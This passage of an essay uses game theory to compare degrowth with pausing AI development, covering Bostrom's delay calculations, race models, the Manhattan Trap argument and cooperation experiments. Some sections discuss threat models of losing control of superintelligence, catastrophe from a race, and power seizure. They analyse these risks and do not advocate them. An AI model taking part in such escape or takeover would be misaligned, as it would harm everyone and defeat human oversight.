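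Some opponents of degrowth seem to think it would do serious harm even if everyone joined. The Critic's *Debunking degrowth* presents the movement as an ideology for people who want to be "poorer and less free". The Economist has associated degrowth with Soviet-era oppression, a comparison that The New Republic's *The British Economist Who Became a Celebrity With an Anti-Growth Pitch* calls lazy.

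British rationing during the world wars is a better test, because a democracy carried it out. *Rationing and Climate Change Mitigation* (Wood, Lawlor and Freear, 2024) draws on that history to argue that rationing could reduce emissions rapidly and fairly. Malnutrition in Britain fell during the Second World War, according to The New Republic's *The Climate Case for Rationing*, but the article also notes that sugar and butter were scarce in wartime, whereas carbon is plentiful and the limit is how much the atmosphere can take. A climate ration would also have to last for decades, and lobbyists would have all that time to try to weaken it.

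How much power a government needs to enforce a limit depends on where the limit applies. It can limit fuel at mines, ports and refineries, where it deals with relatively few companies, or it can check what every household buys. Fear of oppression is a weak objection to a limit at the refinery and a much stronger one to detailed control of what people buy.

### The case against slowing AI together

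Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, now argues that a long delay could be a mistake even if everybody agreed to it. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such a system could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest calculation compares building it at once with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 more years on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the AI immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

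(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before superintelligence, and assumes that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage a year. Waiting is worthwhile for roughly as long as another year of safety work saves more people than another year of ordinary deaths takes. His formula gives the following waits:

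| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Slow progress on safety favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk only slightly each year. When the risk falls by 10% a year, launching after the waits of 8 months and 9.4 years still carries a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone in both cases.

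The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of those now alive. Most people's deaths are further off than the model implies. If the rate is 0.8%, or slightly more to allow for ageing, the same formula gives a wait of about ten years instead of eight months.

Even after Bostrom accounts for further factors, including people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, he finds that the best delay is usually modest. He expects researchers to learn the most about safety once they have a system capable enough to study. He would therefore move quickly until then and pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system for general use.

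All this counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but mentions his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best for those generations if they lower the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

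Living people's interests differ too. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, so slowing AI could be good for some people and bad for others. Not everyone fits this pattern. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The label is not quite right, because Bostrom wants to hurry at first but pause at the end.

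Bostrom also worries about who would control a pause. A government might exempt military work, which would reduce democratic oversight and could help someone seize power. Under an international ban, some signatories might cheat in secret, while a body strong enough to stop them might become totalitarian or never lift the ban. A race has a similar danger, because the winner would control the most capable system. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a reason to design a pause carefully, but only sometimes a reason to reject one.

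Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up part of its lead on extra precautions. This needs no enforcer, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. On this view, unilateral restraint is safer than a rule for everyone. But Bostrom puts present leads at only a few months, so going first would not allow a long pause. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their data centres were idle.

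### How far an AI pause resembles degrowth

Some people sympathetic to degrowth complain that those who worry about AI dismiss degrowth unfairly. They argue that "Growth is good and stopping it is impossible anyway" has the same form as "AI is good and stopping it is impossible anyway", which supporters of an AI pause often hear and do not accept. They conclude that these supporters should look at the evidence on degrowth before rejecting it. But arguments of the same form can have true premises in one case and false ones in the other, so someone can consistently support one kind of restraint and oppose the other.

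Applying the formula for emissions to AI reveals a closer resemblance between the two debates. Let g be the rate at which AI systems become more capable, and d the rate at which safety work reduces the danger per unit of capability. Total danger falls only if d outweighs g. Believers in green growth and optimists about AI both count on a higher d, while advocates of degrowth and of slower AI want a lower g. But emissions are measured in tonnes, while the danger from AI has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure whether an AI company has decoupled capability from danger.

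The sacrifices are less alike. Degrowth would reduce incomes that people already live on, and Parrique expects the economy afterwards to have a much lower GDP and to grow less often. A pause would mainly delay benefits that people do not have yet, and most of its supporters want it to end when AI is safe enough. A pause would therefore be a smaller sacrifice for most people, though perhaps not for those who are ill, if Bostrom is right about the cures.

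A pause would also have to restrain far fewer parties than degrowth, since everybody consumes but only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems. But if AI resembles Schelling's whaling case, a single cheat could make a pause useless, whereas a country that breaks a climate agreement adds only its own emissions.

Beliefs about AI can also change what someone should think about degrowth. Parrique lists AI among the new polluting technologies that green ones have to outpace. But someone who expects AI to make clean energy cheap has a reason to oppose both kinds of restraint, because cheap clean energy could make degrowth unnecessary and slowing AI would delay it.

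## Whether growth and AI development are really prisoner's dilemmas

Players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to no restraint, so someone who thinks restraint would be a mistake even if everyone joined is not in one. People who want joint restraint may not be in one either, depending on how they rank the four payoffs: T for carrying on while the others restrain themselves, R for restraint by all, P for restraint by nobody, and S for restraint alone.

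### Four games in which people say "you first"

If the others restrain themselves, a party chooses between T and R. If they do not, it chooses between P and S. A few changes can turn the ten-party example into any of four games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T, R, P and S in the ten-party example | "You first" amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 27, 20, 0, −7 | A demand to lose |
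| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 0, 20, 0, −10 | A request for assurance |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 27, 20, −15, −7 | A test of nerve |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4.5, −5, 0, −9.5 | A refusal |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other nine do best to carry on even after seeing one party restrain itself, so whoever agrees to go first stays at a payoff of −7.

The example becomes a stag hunt if restraint works only when all ten parties take part, as in Schelling's whaling case. Suppose each party gives up 10 units by restraining itself and gains 30 if all ten do so, but nothing otherwise. A party that carries on while the other nine restrain themselves then ends at 0 instead of 20, so it has no temptation to cheat, but it still fears giving up 10 units for nothing. An advocate can safely go first to reassure the others if they can see the step. Once nine have restrained themselves, the tenth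 does best to join. The ninth can foresee this and joins too, and the same reasoning works back to the advocate. This reasoning fails if one of the ten secretly prefers to carry on, and the others then lose 10 units each.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a disaster will take 15 units from each of the ten parties if nobody restrains itself, and restraint by a single party would prevent it. Restraining alone, at −7, is now better than −15, but each party would much rather leave it to somebody else. A party that convinces the others it will never restrain itself gets one of them to do it instead. If all ten hold out, each ends at −15.

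The party that gains only half a unit from each act of restraint is in deadlock and would not restrain itself even if the other nine went first.

If the parties play only once, a self-interested party that says "you first" will therefore keep its side of the bargain only in a stag hunt. Other games are possible, since two players with two choices each can face twelve different symmetric games, according to *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety risks. In one of them, harmony, restraint is the best choice whatever the other player does, so it doesn't matter who goes first.

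### Playing more than once

Parties in a prisoner's dilemma have more reason to cooperate if they will meet again. Suppose the ten parties choose every year and follow a trigger strategy: each restrains itself as long as all the others have done so, and stops for good once any of them has not. A party that keeps to this gets 20 units a year. One that cheats gets 27 in the first year and 0 from then on. If δ is the weight a party gives to next year's units compared with this year's, keeping to the strategy is worth

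20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ).

A party gains nothing by cheating if this is at least 27, which requires δ to be at least 7/27, or about 0.26. Even a party that values next year's units at only a third of this year's would cooperate.

But the others must notice the cheating. If that takes five years, the cheat collects 27 units in each of those years, and δ has to be at least 0.76 to deter cheating. The others must also carry out their threat, which would leave them with nothing. If the nine honest parties instead ignored the cheating and kept restraining themselves, each would get 17 units a year. They will therefore be tempted to forgive the cheat, and a party that expects to be forgiven will cheat.

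Cooperation also requires that the parties not know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so everyone cheats in it. That removes the punishment for cheating in the round before, so everyone cheats then too, and so on back to the first round. Even without a known end, δ, the weight on the next round, must reflect the chance that there won't be one. If there is a 50% chance each year that one AI company wins the race outright, δ cannot exceed 0.5 from one year to the next, however patient the companies are.

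Repetition also makes going first less risky. A party can restrain itself for a year, see whether the others follow, and stop if they do not, having lost 7 units. If δ is 0.9 and all nine follow from the next year, it gains 180 units, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance that they follow is above about 4%. This assumes that the party can recover from its bad year, which a company that goes bankrupt during the trial cannot do.

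### Households, firms and states

A household that consumes less gets almost none of the benefit, so it faces something close to a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players. Some of its choices are more like a stag hunt. For example, bus services tend to improve as more people use them, so a family can give up its car more easily if its neighbours do too.

Many people also care how they compare with others. Suppose each of the ten parties adds to its result the difference between that result and the average of the other nine. A party that doesn't restrain itself while the others do gets 37 instead of 27, and one that restrains itself alone gets −17 instead of −7. The gain from not restraining rises from 7 to 17, so a fine of 8 units is no longer enough, and trigger strategies work only if δ is at least 0.46. R is still 20 and P is still 0, because the added difference is zero when all ten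 do the same.

Which game firms are in depends a lot on whether clean technology becomes more profitable as it spreads. Mielke and Steudle argued in 2018 that it does, and that green investors are therefore in a stag hunt. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi object that the 2018 model ruled out a prisoner's dilemma because it omitted the damage that dirty technology does to everyone. In their version with many investors, the relative cost of the clean technology decides which game the investors are in. Suppose clean investments earn a tenth more if everybody makes them, while universal dirty investment does harm worth a fifth of what it earns. Their formulas then give a stag hunt if the clean technology costs between 1 and 1.2 times as much as the dirty one, a prisoner's dilemma if it costs between 1.2 times and twice as much, and deadlock if it costs more than that. If the clean technology is cheaper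 than the dirty one, everyone invests in it anyway.

Cheaper solar panels could therefore take firms out of the prisoner's dilemma over emissions, but a firm that wanted to stop growing would still have to survive against competitors that kept growing.

DeCanio and Fremstad claimed in 2013 that governments negotiating about the climate are also in a coordination game, provided they accept the science and see some chance of catastrophe. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi reply that such a government could announce that it will join, and others would have no reason to doubt it. Climate agreements should then rarely fail, but they often do. They add that one country among many is unlikely to tip the world into catastrophe, so each is again tempted to let others act. Both points count against the view that climate talks so far have been a coordination game, though the failures could also mean that some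 governments do not believe the danger is serious.

States also have reason to want growth because it pays for armies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how military rivalry can produce two different games. If building the weapons costs a state 1 unit and lets it take 2 from a state that has none, building is better whatever the rival does. Both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a stag hunt if each side can strike back after an attack. Neither wants to strike a rival that holds back, but if war is coming, striking first is better because it destroys some of the enemy's missiles.

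Economic growth resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as building weapons does, if states would use greater wealth to dominate their neighbours. If they want wealth only for defence, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, and two rivals that shrink their economies together are as safe from each other as before. In both cases, a state has more to fear from cutting back first than a household does, because a conquered state may never get another chance, while a family that loses status can buy a bigger car next year.

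### A worsening environment can weaken the threat

Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi prove that cooperation can become harder as the environment deteriorates. In the two-player version of their model, each player invests in clean or dirty technology. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose a clean investment earns 4 units, plus half a unit for each player who chooses it, while a dirty investment earns 20 but does 10 units of damage to both players. Each player gets 5 if both choose clean and 0 if both choose dirty. If only one chooses dirty, that player gets 10 and the other gets −5.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trigger strategies keep both investments clean if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

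Suppose that cheating sets off a decline that soon cuts what both technologies earn by 40%, while the damage per dirty investment stays the same. Two clean investors then get 3 each, and clean investment is best whatever the other player does. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but players can no longer credibly threaten to invest in dirty technology for ever, the threat that sustained cooperation before the decline, because doing so would soon be against their own interest. A cheat can expect 10 units immediately, 0 during one round of punishment, and 3 in every round after that, instead of 0 for ever. To deter cheating, δ now has to be at least 0.61.

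The result holds only if the decline is bad enough to change the game but not too severe. If the decline left clean investors worse off than the original punishment would have, it would strengthen the threat of punishment. In the case described, however, players who are only moderately patient pollute until the damage forces them to stop, and then get 3 units each instead of the 5 they could have had. Waiting for a crisis to bring countries together is therefore a poor plan, even if a crisis eventually does so.

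### An early model of the race to build AI

Players in these games can only restrain themselves or not, whereas AI developers can take more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this by letting several teams each choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

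A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

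s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If neither side is ahead, the winner takes no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with races in which each team knows only its own capability, or in which no team knows even that. With μ set at 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

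| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous here. Adding teams reduces the danger, though, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. More surprisingly, information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is just behind or just ahead has a strong reason to cut its precautions slightly, while a team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to, because the cut will probably not change who wins.

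This seems to support secrecy only when parties cannot make agreements. The teams in the model cannot, so they can use information only to compete. Parties that want to sustain cooperation with trigger strategies need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Ideally, inspectors would report this without revealing how capable each party is.

We can also use the model to calculate what going first would achieve. Suppose there are two teams, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, and the leader takes full precautions whatever the other team does. The runner-up then wins with a safety level just below 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. The leader's expected payoff drops from 0.3 to 0, so going first is a sacrifice, but it makes everyone considerably safer even though the less careful team wins.

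### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team can never lose more from a disaster than it would gain from success. If it could, the leading team might prefer that nobody built the AI, and the race would no longer be the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and others describe.

People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions for the sake of argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If it could defeat any army, losing control of it would also endanger the state that built it, and the few people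 who commanded it could overpower that state's institutions. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects others to do so. These preferences make the race a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more specifically that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

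Katzke and Futerman think a "non-negligible" probability of these dangers is enough to make mutual restraint preferable. Much of their argument depends on what governments want. It is plausible for a state that wants only security, since that state gains little by dominating rivals that have also held back. A state that wants dominance for its own sake might accept the risk, and the race could still be a prisoner's dilemma for it.

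The LessWrong essay's model can be used to calculate how large the danger must be. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability p. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 units, losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −90, and restraint by both is worth 0.

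| Risk of catastrophe, p | Build alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both build (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | On the boundary |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt |

If W is the value of winning and D the harm done by a catastrophe, the game changes when p passes

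W / (W + D).

The boundary is a 10% risk if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the race may be a stag hunt. But a reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from old age may value winning very highly. If he valued winning as much as he feared a catastrophe, the boundary would be 50%.

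Holding back is still risky past the boundary. At a risk of 20%, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 11% at a risk of 50% and rises to 81% at a risk of 12%. A greater fear of losing also raises the threshold. If losing to a safe rival were worth −100 instead of −10, the 44% would rise to 81%. That fear does not move the boundary, because it does not affect whether a side should build when its rival holds back.

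Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect, because cooperating in a stag hunt never requires certainty that the other side will cooperate. They are right, but how good inspections must be depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. It would be very bad if superintelligence gave its builder a decisive military advantage. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

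### What more detailed models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look at the pace of development instead of whether to build at all. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each of two countries develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace. Let A be the payoff for getting there first, B the payoff for coming second, x the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates, and c the harm to both if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

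(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 30%, the dividing line is a harm of 16 units.

In this model, once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by accelerating too, so mutual acceleration remains stable however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might grow if both accelerated. If it grew enough, a country might prefer to slow down even if its rival accelerated, and the game would become chicken or harmony.

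They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, which ends the game. The prospect of later punishment deters cheating only while AGI still seems far off. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. By this reasoning, an agreement will be harder to sustain if countries wait until AGI is close, unless they have become much more afraid of it by then. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

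In *Racing to the Precipice*, whoever is ahead can take more precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), studies how the game changes when catastrophe can be worse than losing. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses accepts none. Either can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a permanent stop. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

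If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the formulas give a race when C is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement to share the benefits of AI could make restraint easier even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

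Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races in which both choose the same policy. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races. The laggard does best to race because the leader has paused or may do so, and racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The leader has a self-interested reason to go first, but the laggard will not follow its example, so the leader may still want a binding rule.

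Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round they could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe steps also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, notes that the unsafe step is the better choice in every single round and that its drawback comes only later.

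Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose an unsafe step if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after the effects they had predicted failed to appear, so the patterns need confirmation. The experiment suggests that competitors respond to each other, but because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, it cannot show whether a shared catastrophe would make them more careful.

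Most of these models also assume that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose that, with the payoffs in the LessWrong example, one side puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimistic side will build regardless of what its rival does. The worried side would hold back if its rival did, but it knows that the rival will not, so it does best to build too. The worried side's "you first" is therefore a request for assurance, while the optimistic side's is a request that its rival lose. The worried side cannot persuade the optimist to hold back by going first, because the optimist wants to win as well as to avoid being the only one to hold back. It would have to convince the optimist that the risk is above 10%, or help to set up a penalty of more than 5 units for building, which would turn the optimist's game into a stag hunt as well.

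## Whether going first makes others follow

In a prisoner's dilemma, a party that goes first loses unless its step changes what the others do. In the ten-party example, the first party loses 7 units, and three certain followers are enough to recover that loss. If it expects either all nine others to follow or none, the chance that all nine follow must be above 7/27, or about 26%, for it to gain on average. The others may also follow only partway. If each of the nine restrains itself by a share m of the full amount, and the costs and benefits shrink in proportion, the first party ends at 27m − 7, so m must also be above about 26% for it to gain.

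Restraint counts as following only if it would not have happened otherwise. If four parties were about to restrain themselves anyway, a party that did so a week earlier would have received the 12 units from their restraint even if it had not gone first. This makes following hard to measure from history, because we can observe only what happened after somebody went first. Experimenters, however, can run the same game with and without a first mover.

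### People who match what others do

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. The students could keep their tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. A student who contributed a token lost 0.6 tokens overall, while the other three gained 1.2 between them.

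Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then selected one student in each group whose table would count for real money. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity.

A purely self-interested student would have written 0 in every row, and 13 of the 44 did. But 22 were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Another six roughly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

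*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free riding was also frequent. Very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did, which is the laboratory equivalent of holding back regardless of what others do.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, which might encourage a first mover, but most of them gave less than the average they were responding to. Only four of the 22 always matched it exactly, and about 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables exceeded it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the usual decline of cooperation in repeated games to this wish to give a little less than others do.

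Conditional cooperators in this experiment also responded to the average contribution of the other members, and one person has limited influence over that average. In a group of four, if one member gives all 20 tokens and two give nothing, the fourth sees an average of less than 7.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for a party that goes first in the ten-party example. Suppose it restrains itself fully and permanently, three of the others are free riders, and the remaining six each match the average restraint of the other nine parties. Each of the six will settle at a quarter of full restraint, because (1 + 5 × ¼) / 9 = ¼. Together the six restrain themselves as much as one and a half fully restrained parties would, and the first party ends at −2.5.

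Without the free riders, nine exact matchers would gradually move to full restraint, and everyone would reach 20. But if the nine aimed for 70% of the average, they would settle at about 21% of full restraint, and the first party would still lose. Whether the first party gains or loses therefore depends on small differences in how closely people match and how many don't match at all.

Some people may match others' contributions because they misunderstand the game. Ferraro and Vossler, and later Burton-Chellew and colleagues, had people play with computers, so that nobody else could gain from their generosity. About half still gave more when the computers gave more. They may have taken the computers' contributions as a hint about how to play well. If so, they might stop matching once they understood the game better.

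### Groups in which one person contributes first

*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) tested whether having someone contribute first helps. One member of each group, the leader, contributed first, and the others saw the amount before they decided. Purely self-interested players, including leaders, would still give nothing.

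Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, obtained the individual decisions from 14 experiments of this kind. In 11 of them, with a total of 369 groups, some groups had a leader and others did not. The experimenters picked the leaders at random, so the results don't just reflect generous people volunteering to lead. Members of groups with a leader contributed a larger share of what they could give, by 11 to 13 percentage points.

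The average rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four. In experiments by Rivas and Sutter, Gürerk and colleagues, and Gächter and Renner, some groups gave slightly less with a randomly chosen leader than without one. Moxnes and van der Heijden's experiment most resembles pollution, because an investment could damage the other players. For that experiment, the table counts what players put into the harmless alternative.

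| Experiment | Groups without a leader | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moxnes and van der Heijden | 14% | 85% | 25% |
| Güth and colleagues | 40% | 61% | 50% |
| Rivas and Sutter | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Gächter and Renner | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Gürerk and colleagues | 56% | 56% | 46% |
| Average of all the experiments | 38% | 60% | 48% |

Leaders raised contributions most in groups that otherwise gave little. In three of the four comparisons where leaderless groups already gave more than half, adding a leader lowered the average contribution. Perhaps people who cooperate anyway don't need an example. Chance could also explain part of this pattern, since leaders look more effective when the comparison group happens to give unusually little.

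In the pollution experiment, the leaders gave 71 percentage points more than people in leaderless groups, and each follower gave only 11 points more. That gap is discouraging for anyone who hopes a generous example will lead others to pollute less, though it comes from one experiment with 12 groups of each kind.

Leaders end up roughly as well off as members of leaderless groups, while followers gain. Suppose four people start with 20 tokens each, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member. At the overall average contributions, the leader ends with about 24.3 tokens and each follower with 26.7, compared with 24.5 for a member of a leaderless group. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, also finds that leaders gain less than followers but are usually no worse off than people in groups without a leader. It reports that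 followers give about 79% of what the leader gives.

Going first may require a larger sacrifice from a company or country than it did from these leaders. People in leaderless groups already gave 38%, and the average leader gave only 22 percentage points more. A party whose rivals are doing nothing would have to exceed them by much more.

It is also unclear how much of the followers' behaviour the leaders caused. In the combined data, each follower gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, the leader would gain from giving an extra token if it led each follower to give more than 0.5 extra. But some of the 0.7 must reflect earlier cooperation, because leaders also respond to followers, and both tend to give more after a round in which the group cooperated well.

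Leaders influence followers less in larger groups. One of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates implies that a follower adds about 0.75 tokens for each extra token from the leader in a group of three, but only 0.54 in a group of six. If the decline continued in a straight line, the figure for a group of ten would be 0.26, almost exactly the break-even point in the ten-party example. Another of their estimates would put it at 0.1. Neither extrapolation is reliable, because the data stop at groups of six, but the downward trend suggests that one consumer among millions would have little influence on the others.

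Leadership also seems to slow the decay of cooperation. Contributions fell by about 1.2 percentage points a round without a leader and by 0.7 with one. This difference is not statistically significant if one large experiment by Eisenkopf and Walter is excluded, so this result is weaker than the overall rise.

Real parties also differ in how much they stand to gain. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, studied this with 236 people in groups of four. Two members of each group got 0.4 from every token put into the shared project, and two got 0.8. Leaders had only a small effect. In groups where members could volunteer to lead, low-return volunteers raised contributions, but the others exploited them so heavily that they volunteered less and less. The followers may have been acting fairly by their own standards. High-return members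 tended to think that everyone should contribute equally, and low-return members that everyone should end up with equal earnings.

Leaders raise contributions more when they have some power over the others. In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, contributions rose further when the leader could exclude a member from the group, but only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when they could choose whether to have one. Gürerk and colleagues found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than example did, and that example added nothing once a leader could reward or punish. On this evidence, an advocate of restraint who has to choose between setting an example and obtaining a rule with penalties would do better with the rule.

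### Advisers who take their own advice

In these experiments the leader's contribution helps the followers directly. An advocate who gives up flying does almost nothing for any one listener, but may be more convincing, since people tend to trust speakers less when their conduct contradicts their message.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher advises his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and he recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. A listener then asks about the researcher's own home, which is modest with a low energy bill in one version and large with a high bill in the other.

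On a scale from −1 to +1, readers gave the researcher in the modest house an average credibility of 0.51 and the one in the large house 0.07. Support for the policy was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher lived in the large house. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the gap was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The drop in credibility is less impressive than it looks, because one of the six questions behind the score asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. In the version with the large house, it plainly wasn't. That question alone could account for up to 0.33 of the 0.44 difference. The effect on policy support, at a twentieth of the scale, is a fairer measure.

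Every version of the survey also mentioned the researcher's home, so the results cannot show whether a small footprint wins support or a large one loses it. If only the second is true, advocates need to avoid conspicuous excess but gain no support by cutting their footprint further.

A second survey, of 1,772 people, suggests that a moderate cut is enough to make a researcher credible. Respondents found a researcher who had cut back from flying all over the world to two trips a year about as credible as one who had always had a low footprint. This fits Johnson's view that a limited cut can convince the neighbours.

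After earlier surveys of about 3,000 Americans, Attari had said that advocates of energy conservation "need to be the change they wish to see", according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). That is strong advice to base on answers to online surveys. In the later paper, Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how stated intentions relate to behaviour, or how far support for a policy leads to political action.

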